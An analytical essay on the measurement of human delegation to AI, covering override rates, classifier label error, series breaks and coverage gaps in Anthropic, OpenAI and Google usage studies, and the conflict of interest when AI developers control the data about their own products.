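| Time left to reverse a decision | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days | Rarely |

The override rate is the share of an agent's proposals that a person refuses or reverses. A developer could calculate part of it from permission requests. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for such requests, which implies that users turn down about 7%. This figure mixes requests to open a file with requests to delete one, so a breakdown by stakes would be much more useful.

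A low override rate is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the person is inattentive or that the agent is excellent. The bank could check by occasionally inserting a plainly wrong recommendation and counting how often the officer catches it. Only the bank, as the customer, could easily run this test, and it would need to stop any loan approved on a planted recommendation from going through.

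The edits people make before using an agent's work are a similarly limited measure of their involvement. If a user revises a report with the agent's help, or the agent later reopens the file, the log may show what changed, but it doesn't capture edits made elsewhere. A high rate of edits can also make people look more involved than they are if most of the changes are to punctuation.

A developer's existing records could be most useful for measuring review time. When users approve proposals inside the product, the log can include the time between the agent's proposal and the user's answer. A very short gap can rule out careful review, because nobody can read a 40-page credit file in ten seconds, but a long gap can't confirm it, since the officer may have been doing something else. A developer could therefore publish the share of approvals that came too quickly for anyone to have read the proposal,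 leaving out approvals by people who had been watching the agent work all along.

Reversibility determines how much the other three matter. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) observed 20 students as they used OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for everyday tasks. They often put up with imperfect output, but not with unauthorized actions that were irreversible or visible to other people. Anthropic's classifier judged only 0.8% of agents' actions on its API to be irreversible, but it assessed one action at a time. Writing "decline" in a file is easy to undo, but undoing it won't help an applicant who has already lost a house because of it. The three-day delay protects the applicant only if someone at the bank looks at the decision within those three days.

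Wilmers and colleagues could compare agents' activity with employees' output, calendars and interviews because Anthropic is both the developer and the employer. In the loan example, the developer has the agent's running time, while the bank has the officer's edits and reversals and the record of which borrowers defaulted. Neither could calculate all four measures without the other's records.

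## Whether the labels are accurate enough to show a slow change

Even when a change in delegation shows up in a developer's logs, a classifier still has to detect it. A gradual change might be only a percentage point or two a year, and labeling errors can easily be larger than that.

### Sampling error and label error

The samples are large enough to show a slow change. If people delegate in 40% of conversations, the share in a random sample of a million independent conversations will typically differ from the true share by about 0.05 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 1,000,000)). Conversations by the same person resemble each other, so a real sample is less precise than this. But even if each person contributed ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, the standard error would be only about 0.11 points.

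Smaller samples also suffice for worldwide figures. The first version of OpenAI's Signals data used 100,000 messages a month, which gives a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points for a 40% share. OpenAI also adds random noise for privacy, but its formula implies an error of at most a couple of dozen messages in a typical count. For worldwide shares, this matters less than rounding to the nearest 0.1 points. Figures for a single US state are less precise because they are based on far fewer messages.

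Label errors, however, don't shrink as the sample grows. Suppose that a classifier sorts conversations into delegated and not delegated. Its sensitivity is the share of delegated conversations that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of all other conversations that it labels correctly. The share it reports is:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

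The first part counts the delegated conversations that the classifier finds, and the second counts the ones it wrongly adds. Here is what happens to an invented classifier when people delegate more, and when the classifier simply gets worse:

| | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 85% | 85% | 43% |
| People delegate more | 45% | 85% | 85% | 46.5% |
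| The classifier gets worse | 40% | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The published figures would rise by 3.5 points if people delegated more and by 3 points if only the classifier changed. Even a sample of a billion conversations wouldn't help a reader tell which had happened.

If the classifier's accuracy stays the same, its errors only make real changes look smaller. With sensitivity and specificity both at 85%, a one-point rise in delegation over a year would raise the observed share by 0.7 points. But if the accuracy changes, the observed share can change even when delegation doesn't. A fall in specificity of just 1.2 points would produce the same rise.

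Accuracy can change even if the company doesn't update the classifier, because people's conversations change. For example, Chatterji and colleagues cut off every ChatGPT message after 5,000 characters before labeling it. If users start pasting in longer contracts and reports, the classifier will miss more of their messages, possibly including the request.

Rare behaviour is the hardest to track. Suppose that people hand over a serious decision in one conversation in 1,000, and a classifier detects these conversations with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99%. It will flag about 1.08% of all conversations, and more than nine in ten of those flags will be wrong. If the rate of such decisions then doubles, the flagged share will rise only to 1.17%.

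### How the companies have checked their labels

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, someone has to decide which label is right, which is difficult when the label concerns what a user wanted. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that they never directly observe the truth, and describe their labels as the best guesses a human would make. They compared the classifiers' labels with human judgments on conversations from the public WildChat collection, and report that the two "correlate highly".

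The people who judged the conversations often disagreed with each other, though. A critique on the blog Thoughtful Technologist points out that the test used only 149 conversations, and it gives the raters' agreement for two of the labels as kappa scores:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. For the topic of a conversation, kappa was 0.46, which means the raters agreed about 57% of the time if they would have agreed 20% of the time by chance. For interaction quality, a guess at whether the user was satisfied with the answer, kappa was only 0.13. Trends in that label deserve very little trust, though it has little to do with delegation.

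The blog's author also had trouble separating asking from doing. The classifier labeled a question about how an email "should look more professional" as asking, although the user presumably wanted a better email. It labeled a terse query about a setting in a software installation as doing, although the user may only have wanted to look something up. Both labels seem defensible, and when reasonable people can't agree on whether a request is delegation, the formula has no single true share to recover.

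Testing on WildChat raises a further doubt, because some questions in Anthropic's 2026 pilot with outside researchers worked on WildChat but gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's bias towards casual and creative use. OpenAI's classifiers could also be less accurate on real ChatGPT conversations than on WildChat, although WildChat may be a better match for ChatGPT's consumer traffic, which is mostly casual too. Chatterji and colleagues also released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, so anyone can check the classifiers' work against the text.

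Anthropic's early checks mostly covered topics. It tested Clio on invented conversations with preset topics, and Clio recovered the right topic for 94% of them. Anthropic also checked cluster assignments by hand and reports that about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. It warns against citing these results in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which it did not test.

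The same caution should apply to the automation share. Judging whether the user refined a draft or only passed along feedback is much harder than recognizing that a conversation is about tax. Handa and colleagues checked some conversations by hand for the first Economic Index study, and Chatterji and colleagues describe that check as covering 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 chosen at random. A sample of 100 can reveal that a classifier is badly wrong, but it is too small to show that accuracy has fallen by a few points.

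OpenAI's check of its Codex user categories looks more impressive. Johnston and colleagues compared the categories with the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier had put over 90% of the engineers in the developer category and over 90% of the sales staff in the general knowledge worker category.

But engineers and salespeople are probably the easiest cases. Each user's category is also the most common label among their requests over 30 days, so it can be right even when many of those labels are wrong. If a classifier choosing between two labels were right on 70% of requests, the most common label over 21 requests would be right about 97% of the time, as long as the errors were independent. So the test supports the count of developers among Codex users, but it is much weaker evidence that the label on any one request is accurate.

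Estimates of how long a task would take without AI are easier to check, because researchers can time people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was one of the three outside groups in Anthropic's pilot. It compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers. Anthropic reports that the estimates correlated with the actual times, though METR's analysis was still under way.

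This agrees with Johnston and colleagues' test on competitive programming problems, but a correlation only shows that the model can tell longer tasks from shorter ones. It would be the same if every estimate were doubled. That matters for any figure with a cutoff, such as the share of users who request a job of eight hours or more. If a new classifier gave estimates a third higher than the old one, jobs previously estimated at six hours would start to count.

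### Questions that produce misleading answers

Anthropic's guidance for the pilot's researchers, published in August 2026, describes several ways Claude's answers can mislead even when Claude has read the conversation properly. The most basic is the wording of the question. A researcher who asks whether the user "relied on" Claude may get a different share of conversations from one who asks whether the user "deferred to" it.

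Claude will also answer a question when the conversation contains no answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running and might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes it, because they seem to prefer sitting still. The consequences are worse when the question is about a problem. If researchers ask how the user gave up control in each conversation, Claude will find some loss of control in all of them, including a request for a pancake recipe.

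Anthropic therefore recommends giving Claude the option to answer "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to pick out the relevant conversations. It strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from questions that lack that option.

The companies' main measures of delegation differ in whether the model must choose one of the categories. Anthropic's prompt for the five interaction patterns accepts "None", while OpenAI's prompt for work-related messages accepts only 1 or 0. Chatterji and colleagues added an "uncertain" option to the work prompt and got similar overall results, which is reassuring. Their prompt for asking, doing and expressing also lacks such an option, but messages that fit neither asking nor doing can at least be labeled expressing.

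Clio's cluster descriptions can also "assume the worst". This is partly deliberate, because safety was one of Clio's original purposes. Under its instructions, Claude should slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour and should not hesitate to name sensitive subjects. Anthropic says that Claude's tendency to find fault adds to this. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy". Descriptions also tend to emphasize the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so the typical conversation is milder than the description.

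Someone looking for a gradual loss of human judgment can easily miss this bias because it produces the result they expect. A cluster called "Users surrender major life decisions to AI" might consist mostly of people who asked for advice and then argued with it. Such a cluster is a good reason to investigate further, but its size does not measure how many people surrendered a decision.

If the labels always exaggerated harm to the same degree, the trend would remain intact. But the degree depends partly on the Claude model that assigns the labels, and Anthropic replaces its models often. If a newer model exaggerated less, reported harm would fall even if people's behavior stayed the same.

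### Breaks in the series so far

A series break is a change of method that makes earlier and later figures hard to compare. The published data already have several:

| Date | Change | Effect on the figures |
|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | Anthropic changes the model behind its classifier | An older model lowers the August automation share from 49% to 45% |
| November 2025 | Anthropic adds users on its Max plan to the chat sample | Unknown |
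| February 2026 | Claude Code makes up much of the sampled API traffic | Probably lowers the API automation share |
| 2026 | OpenAI's Signals data replace the sampling method of the ChatGPT study | "Some variations in reported shares" |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic replaces weekly samples with continuous ones and groups Cowork with chat | Unknown |

Chatterji and colleagues drew conversations at random and then one message from each, while OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes drawing messages directly for Signals. Drawing messages directly gives long conversations more weight, as Clio's sampling by reply does. If long conversations are mostly about producing documents, the new method will give a higher share of "doing" and a lower share of "asking" for the same usage. Someone who joined the study's figures to the Signals figures could mistake the difference for a shift towards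 delegation. The Signals data set is also now at version 3.0, so it is safer to download the whole series again than to add new months to an old file.

Anthropic had a good reason to replace its weekly samples with continuous data. In the continuous data, the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rises from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample includes both, but it can't average out seasonal changes. On April 14, 2026, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week would not have represented the year well.

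Anthropic could continue the old series despite the new sampling by taking the same week of August from its continuous data each year and reporting the automation share for chat alone. The results would be comparable with August 2025 if the classifier were also the same. Including Cowork is a bigger obstacle to comparison because Cowork is an agent. As more people use it, the combined figure for chat and Cowork will probably show more delegation even if nobody changes how they chat.

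Chatterji and colleagues excluded messages from logged-out ChatGPT users throughout their study to avoid a break in the data. People could use ChatGPT without logging in from April 2024, but OpenAI's data set included their messages only from March 2025, and adding them at that point would have changed the mix of users.

### Which changes are larger than the errors

These problems affect some trends much more than others. The four-point rise in the chat app's automation share during 2025 may be real, but two Claude models differed by at least that much when they labeled the same August conversations, so the labels aren't stable enough to show it.

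The decline in the share of ChatGPT messages labeled doing is much stronger evidence. In July 2024, asking and doing were about equal and just under 8% of messages were expressing, so doing made up about 46%. By late June 2025, it had fallen to 34.6%. Chatterji and colleagues labeled the whole period with the same model, GPT-5 mini, so a change of classifier can't explain the decline. If sensitivity and specificity both started at 85%, sensitivity alone would have had to fall to about 59% to produce the decline with no real change in the share of doing. Ordinary changes in what people write seem unlikely to reduce one classifier's sensitivity that much.

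The study excludes conversations that users have deleted, and users had more time to delete those from 2024. If they were more likely to delete quick questions than finished documents, the data would overstate the share of doing in the older months. This might explain part of the decline, but probably not all 11 points.

Label errors are also unlikely to explain why the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request of eight hours or more grew about twelvefold in five months. A single wrongly labeled request is enough to count a user, so false labels can add up as people make more requests. But the December figure already includes that month's false labels, so at a steady error rate, false labels could produce the later figure only if people also made many times as many requests. People may also have begun to write longer and more detailed requests, which would make the same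 jobs look bigger to a classifier that relies on the text. This could have inflated the growth, but is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

The error bars in such studies don't account for errors in the labels. Johnston and colleagues calculate the error bars they give for the mix of tasks by repeatedly resampling the users in their data. They say these bars reflect sampling uncertainty, which is how much the result depends on which users happened to be in the sample. A figure with a narrow error bar can therefore still be off by several percentage points.

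### Relabeling, parallel runs and a fixed test set

The simplest remedy is to relabel old conversations whenever the classifier changes, so that every point in the series comes from the same model and prompt. Chatterji and colleagues did this in effect, since GPT-5 mini did not exist when people wrote most of the messages it labeled. The first Signals data set uses the same model and prompts for the whole period from July 2024 to December 2025. But relabeling requires the company to keep old conversations, which conflicts with deleting them to protect privacy.

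A company that can't keep old conversations can run the old and new classifiers on the same new sample and publish both results. If the new classifier gives 49% and the old one 45%, readers know that four points of any apparent rise come from the switch. Anthropic ran this kind of test when it compared two models on the August 2025 conversations, and that comparison is the main reason outsiders know how unstable the automation share is. The test would be more useful if every edition included it.

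Parallel runs measure how far two classifiers disagree, but not which is right. The four-point adjustment also applies only to conversations like those in the sample. If the classifiers disagree mainly about programming, and programmers then move from chat to agents, the right adjustment for chat will shrink.

To find out which classifier is more accurate, a company needs to run each one on the same set of hand-labeled conversations and publish the sensitivity and specificity for each label. OpenAI's 149 WildChat conversations are a start. The company would have to keep the original set to detect changes in the classifier. It would also have to add new conversations each year to detect the effect of changes in use, because a test from 2025 can't show how a classifier will handle conversations from 2027.

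The conversations would have to come from people who had agreed to let others read them. WildChat already provides some chat conversations, and Johnston and colleagues cite SWE-chat, a 2026 collection of open-source developers' real coding sessions with agents. Neither includes many lawyers or loan officers, so a company would probably have to recruit volunteers in those jobs.

A test set would also let readers correct the published share by turning the formula around:

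true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed share of 43% and both accuracies at 85%, this correction recovers the true 40%. But it works only if the accuracies are known precisely. If 60% of a 149-conversation test set were not delegated, the estimate of specificity would rest on about 89 conversations, and a result of 85% could be off by more than seven points in either direction. The corrected share could then be anywhere from about 33% to 46%, a range too wide to detect a slow change. Estimating specificity to within one point would take about 4,900 non-delegated conversations, or roughly 8,200 conversations in total. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 270 hours.

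## Work that the published figures leave out

Even a perfectly accurate classifier labels only the conversations in its sample, and a lot of the work that people give to AI never gets into one. Suppose that the bank in the loan example stops using its agent and its loan officer, and writes a program that sends each application to a language model and carries out the answer. Whether that program affects any published percentage depends mostly on how the bank gets the model:

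- It can send its requests directly to Anthropic's API. Anthropic may then sample them for the Economic Index.
- It can rent Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The June 2026 edition of the Index leaves these requests out, because Anthropic limits its API data to traffic that comes to it directly.
- It can buy loan software with a model built in. The model's developer may sample the requests, but its customer is the software company, so it may not know that a bank is involved.
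- It can download an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run on their own computers. If the bank does this, no AI developer has any record of the requests.

The program does the same work and settles the same loans in all four cases.

### What each study covers

In July 2026, Google published its first large study of this kind, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026). It covers nearly 15 million interactions from two weeks of April in the Gemini app, AI Mode (a conversational version of Google's search engine) and the Gemini API. Like Anthropic, Google has a model summarize conversations and group similar summaries, and it discards any group with fewer than 10 users.

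The main studies cover quite different things:

| Study | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, chat | Individual plans, in the samples through November 2025 | Business plans, in those samples |
| Economic Index, API | Requests that customers send directly to Anthropic | Claude rented through cloud providers |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT on consumer accounts | Business and school accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18 or opted out of training, deleted conversations |
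| OpenAI's Signals | ChatGPT on consumer accounts | Business and school versions, Codex |
| Johnston and colleagues | Codex and ChatGPT, including business customers | Codex turns that run in batch scripts, other companies' software built on OpenAI's models |
| Iscenko and colleagues | The Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid use of the Gemini API | Paid use of the API (including businesses on Google Cloud), Workspace, Translate, Maps, AI Overviews, the coding tool Antigravity and several other products |

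The three outside studies of Claude data in 2026 used conversations from Claude.ai or Claude Code, according to Anthropic, so they did not cover other companies' software. OpenAI's report on enterprise customers provides some of the missing data for business plans, but its main figures describe employees who use ChatGPT and Codex. Per-employee figures are poorly suited to measuring work done by programs that run without an employee at the keyboard.

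No single developer's usage data can represent how people use other developers' products. Anthropic classed 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work in November 2025, while Iscenko and colleagues put the figure at 14% for Google's two conversational products. The definitions of work differ somewhat, but the products also attract different people. AI Mode had over a billion monthly users and the Gemini app over 900 million in May 2026, and many of them were presumably looking something up. Delegation could therefore increase among Claude users without a similar increase among the much larger number of people who use Google's products.

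### Decisions built into business processes

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice hands over at most one decision, and chooses again next time whether to ask. A business process handles every case the same way until somebody changes it. The bank handles 100 applications a week, so a single decision to install its program would hand over about 5,200 loan decisions a year. If people are gradually handing decisions to AI, they are probably most likely to do so permanently in business processes, which the published studies cover least.

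The Economic Index is the main exception, because Anthropic has sampled API traffic since August 2025. But the customers in the first sample accounted for only about half of API use. Johnston and colleagues deliberately leave out batch scripts, and Google's researchers can only count paid API requests by country, because they cannot see what the requests contain. That restriction presumably protects business customers, who would not want a supplier to study records such as loan files, but it means that Google's figures don't show what companies use the paid API for.

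Partial coverage can also produce a misleading trend. Suppose ten companies each send Anthropic 1,000 automated requests a day, and other API customers send 5,000 requests a day in which a person is closely involved. The automation share is 10,000 out of 15,000, or 67%. Four of the companies then move their requests to a cloud provider. The published share falls to 6,000 out of 11,000, or 55%, although everyone is automating as much as before. Companies with the most automated traffic may well be the most likely to move, since a small saving on each request matters more to them.

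The missing traffic may not involve much new delegation. A lot of it probably consists of narrow jobs such as tagging invoices or translating product descriptions, and Anthropic found that API customers gave Claude less autonomy on average than people in the chat app did. People had already handed many standing decisions to software before language models existed. A bank that replaces a credit-scoring formula with a model takes no decision away from a loan officer. But a narrow choice can matter a great deal when a program makes it thousands of times. A model that can only approve or decline a loan would get the same autonomy score whether the bank had one applicant or 5,000.

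In Google's study, Iscenko and colleagues report that attempts to automate a task from start to finish made up less than 10% of conversations about "non-routine cognitive work", such as design or testing a hypothesis. They conclude that their data don't support claims that AI is about to cause massive automation of white-collar work. The data are good evidence about how people use a chat app or a search engine, but they leave out the paid API and Google's agentic coding tool, where one would expect to find most of the automation. Anthropic's automation share was far higher in the API than in chat in November 2025. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that professional use by large companies may be under-represented, and plan to widen the study.

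### The AI Observatory

The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at MIT, Stanford and other institutions, tries to describe AI use without relying on the developers. Anka Reuel, who leads it with Shayne Longpre, says there is "no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports (Guo, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, MIT Technology Review). The project combines seven existing collections of conversations that people agreed to share. Together they contain 24,521 conversations, with 85,633 exchanges, from about 5,000 users and 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

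MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a news digest, gives a fuller account of the method. The data sources include WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT and a set of shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The researchers label the conversations using 145 features that cover what the user wants, how the model responds, the topic and any sensitive content. They publish the labels but not the conversations.

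Their best-known result concerns scope. The researchers reproduced Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations and applied it to their own collection, and it removed 48% of the conversations. Those conversations contained far more sensitive material:

| Content | Conversations the filter removed | Comparison figure |
|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.66% |
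| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% |

It is unclear what the second column measures. MINT Research attributes these figures to "Anthropic's analysis", which could mean either Anthropic's own data or the Observatory conversations that passed Anthropic's filter. The second seems more likely, because a fair comparison needs the same labels on both groups. If 31.2% describes the 52% of conversations that passed, then about 37% of the whole collection involved health or relationships. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) supports this reading, since it applied the Observatory's categories to three of the same sources and found between 35% and 37% in each.

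On this interpretation, the filter would remove about 57% of conversations about health and relationships, 82% of those with harassment or hate, and 87% of those with sexual content. The conversations about health and relationships matter most for the transfer of decisions. Sharma and colleagues found that they were much more likely than conversations about software to put a user's judgment at risk. If a person lets a chatbot decide whether to leave a marriage, for example, a study of work would not count that decision, even though it is an important one to hand over.

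That describes the gap fairly, but it is a weak criticism of Anthropic, because an index of economic activity is supposed to concentrate on work, just as employment statistics leave out people's marriages. Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams, and that independent research matters. Later editions also cover personal use. The June 2026 edition gives its share for each day of the week and reports that emotional support and medical questions became more common at weekends. But the Index lacks a detailed breakdown of sensitive personal use, so its figures don't describe everything people do with Claude.

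### Who donates conversations

The Observatory's own sample is unrepresentative in other ways, which is a bigger problem than its size because a larger sample from the same places would have the same kinds of users. With 24,521 conversations, the standard error of a typical share would be only about half a percentage point. But the conversations are spread over 52 models, an average of fewer than 500 each, which is a small number for comparing models or following a trend.

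People choose to use these services and agree to share what they write. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses some of the same public collections, says that none is a random sample of how people use AI and does not estimate population rates from them. WildChat comes from a free public chatbot that recorded conversations with users' consent. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls it probably the best public data set available, but notes that heavy users dominate it more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. People may also hold back sensitive conversations when they know researchers will read them. If so, the Observatory's already high figures for sensitive use are too low.

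*Dataset Signatures* shows how much the choice of collection matters. Its researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which of two collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages and the order of turns. It was right 83% of the time for LMSYS and ShareGPT, and 63% even for two versions of WildChat, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers could still tell collections apart after matching them on broad topics and types of request, so weighting the data by topic would not make one collection a safe substitute for another.

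The shares also vary widely between data sets. Requests for advice and recommendations appear in about 29% of conversations in WildChat and LMSYS, and in 57% of those in ShareGPT. If a pooled data set took 20% of its conversations from ShareGPT one year and 40% the next, with the rest from the other two, the share with requests for advice would rise from about 35% to 40%, even if nobody's habits had changed. That rise is larger than the change in Claude's automation share during 2025.

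The same problem affects the Observatory's comparisons between models. It found more coding with Anthropic's models, more roleplay with Gemini, more homework with ChatGPT and more politics with Grok. Some of these differences are surely real. But one of the seven collections consists entirely of Grok conversations that people chose to share, and people may be more willing to share an argument about the news than a request for help with a spreadsheet formula.

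Conversations in WildChat also became longer between 2023 and 2025 and included more small talk, which the Observatory's researchers interpret as growing use of chatbots for company. That is possible, but the service added newer models over those years, and its users may have changed. The data consist of chats and end in 2025, before most of the growth in agent use that OpenAI has reported, so they can't fill the gap in evidence about automated business processes.

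Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* is more recent and has far more data on one product. For this project, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, or about 52 each. With a year of data, the researchers could in principle check whether the same people began to delegate more, which is very hard to do with the companies' published samples. The headline results so far concern subjects and times of day. Health is the largest subject, at one conversation in ten. The Observatory's much higher figure is compatible with this, because it also counts topics that come up along the way, while Rutgers counts only the main subject of each conversation.

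### Traffic, telemetry and surveys

Other sources cover more people but record less about each. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors to the websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from February 2024 to March 2026. This lets outsiders compare developers by one method, but a visit counts the same whether someone checked a spelling or had a contract written. The count also omits automated processes, which don't visit the websites.

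*Measuring AI Diffusion* uses Microsoft's records to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI tools in each of 148 economies, adjusting for access to devices and use on phones. Microsoft's data on the content of conversations are narrower. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) sampled up to 250 users per country from the free Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, leaving out anyone with fewer than five conversations. A free chatbot from 2024 is a poor guide to what office workers now delegate to the AI built into their document and email software.

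The use of open-weight models is even harder to track. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, can count tokens for both open and closed models. But its counts cover only customers who choose to use the service, and a bank that runs a model on its own machines has no reason to use it.

None of these counts measures how much any one person relies on AI. Epoch AI judged in *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* that people were probably using language models much more intensively than before. It considered the evidence still limited, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew how much of ChatGPT's output went to a small number of heavy users.

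Surveys can capture use that no single developer records, because people can report on every product they use, including software with built-in models. *How people use AI in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) summarizes a Reuters Institute survey of a little over 2,000 people in each of nine countries, which found AI use rising in all nine, especially use of AI embedded in other applications. But people can report only what they notice. An employee may not realize that a language model ranked the job applications on her screen, and neither she nor the applicants would mention it in a survey.

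Surveys and usage data differ considerably on which work people use AI for. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) compared data from chats with a survey that asked US workers which tasks they used AI for. The top 5% of tasks accounted for 19% of use in the survey and 57% in the chat data, and the correlation between the two measures was below 0.4.

Part of the explanation is that classifiers assign too many conversations to a few generic O*NET tasks. An insurance adjuster's letter rejecting a claim and a head teacher's letter announcing a school fair might both count simply as writing letters. This makes AI use look more concentrated than it is. It could also hide a change in who makes decisions, such as whether to reject a claim.

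### What people say AI can do

In a survey launched in April 2026 and reported on in June, Anthropic asked Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, with five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". It compared the answers, which it calls reported exposure, with observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that it has already seen people do with Claude. Across occupations, reported exposure tended to rise with observed exposure, but it was consistently higher.

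The survey question was about what AI could do, not what people had it do, so the difference doesn't measure delegation that the logs miss. An accountant may believe that AI could prepare a tax return and still prepare every return herself. Anthropic comes close to treating the difference as missed delegation when it writes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. One is that nobody does every task in their occupation. If an occupation has ten listed tasks and Claude users have been observed doing three of them, observed exposure is 30%. A worker whose job consists of those three tasks and one other could truthfully answer 75%, even if no AI use went unrecorded. The other reason is that the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than average, and who may have jobs that suit it unusually well. Another likely reason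 for the difference is that respondents were asked about AI in general, while the logs cover only Claude.

The survey was not meant to represent all workers. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up roughly 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removed many of the people who delegate least.

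The most useful cross-check may be a simple comparison of respondents' jobs with the task labels on Claude sessions. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other things, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. A reader who relied on the task labels would therefore greatly underestimate how many people with authority over others use Claude. A manager's request to summarize five job candidates may be labelled as clerical work, even though the summary could determine whom she hires.

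## What follows when the measured company controls the measurement

Most of the figures on delegation come from the companies that sell the AI. When Anka Reuel of the AI Observatory told Guo that there was "no independent source to corroborate" them, she was making part of a longer sceptical argument:

1. Only the developer has the raw logs.
2. The developer decides which questions to ask, whose conversations to sample, how to define its terms and when to publish.
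3. The developer has an interest in the answers.
4. Outsiders can't check the results.
5. So people could hand over much more of their judgment without the public learning of it, even if every statement the developer published was true.

Suppose a developer finds that, over a year, the automation share in chat fell from 45% to 42%, agents' share of output tokens rose from 10% to 40%, and loan officers went from rejecting 8% of an agent's recommendations to rejecting 1%. If the developer publishes only the chat figure, readers will wrongly conclude that people are delegating slightly less, even though the figure is accurate.

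### Control over the logs and the questions

Only the developer can draw a random sample from all users' conversations. Anthropic itself describes data on real use as concentrated in "a handful of labs". Users can still keep their own conversations, which is how Rutgers University could collect them from volunteers, and a business can store every request it sends through an API.

*Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* argues that this sort of control makes social media harder to study than drugs, tobacco or food, because academics in those fields can often produce their own data. With enough money, someone who distrusts a drug company's trial can run another one. A figure about last year's Claude conversations is harder to check, because volunteers recruited for a new study may not resemble the people in the original sample.

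Developers control the questions, and Anthropic says that the analyses labs publish "often answer the lab's questions" instead of those of outside researchers. Developers' choices can change the findings a lot without any dishonesty. Moving feedback loops into the automation category raised its share from 21.3% to 53.8%. A reader who saw only the Economic Index figures for August 2025 would also have seen a more dramatic trend than one who waited for November.

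Published definitions offer some protection because readers can see an odd category and object to it, but it's much harder for them to notice a question that nobody asked.

### Reasons to exaggerate delegation and reasons to play it down

High delegation figures help a company sell agents, because it wants customers to believe that other firms already rely on them and investors to expect that reliance to grow. The Codex study went first to the news site Axios, which reported it under the headline *AI agents are here for real this time*. According to Axios, 70.2% of Codex users in the sample had sent a request estimated to save a person more than an hour. But Johnston and colleagues had estimated how long the requests would take a person, not how much time the agent saved, and an agent can fail at a long job and save none. Axios did mention that the sample was small and that most people still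 only chat with AI.

A company that sells AI also has reasons to make it look like a helper. Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, co-wrote both the ChatGPT and the Codex studies. In October 2025, he told a conference that AI was "more of an accelerant to what you're doing, rather than a substitute" and that the ChatGPT paper could be useful to elected officials and government staff, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025).

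That was a reasonable summary of one result, since "asking" was the largest category of ChatGPT messages. But the same paper classed 56% of work messages as "doing", so Chatterji could equally have told officials that most messages at work asked ChatGPT to produce something. Eight months later, the Codex paper described a shift from consultation to delegation. This shows that the company can choose which true account to give each audience. I don't think it shows that OpenAI distorted its numbers, because people use chatbots and agents differently.

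Anthropic's public message has been less reassuring to workers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that people deserved to know about possible "large job displacement effects", Route Fifty also reports. However, such a warning suggests to investors that the product is powerful.

Because the interests conflict, a reader can't correct for them by assuming that every figure is too high by the same percentage. Some useful figures may also serve neither interest. The override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that customers reject, comes closest to measuring who decides. But a high rate makes the agent look unreliable, and a very low one may make a regulator wonder whether anyone is checking. Developers therefore have little commercial reason to publish it, though they might anyway, just as Anthropic published figures on automatic approval and interruptions.

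### Who wrote and reviewed the Codex paper

The Codex study's six authors all list OpenAI as an affiliation, though Axios's attribution to OpenAI, Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania makes it sound like a project of four separate institutions. Chatterji is the author from Duke. The acknowledgements disclose that David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Pennsylvania's Wharton School worked on the study as paid contractors for OpenAI.

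The acknowledgements also list four people who reviewed the paper, but not their roles or whether they asked for changes. One is Sarah Friar, who joined OpenAI as chief financial officer in 2024. She may have had a good reason to review it, such as keeping confidential business figures out, but she also has about as direct an interest as anyone in how investors see the growth of Codex.

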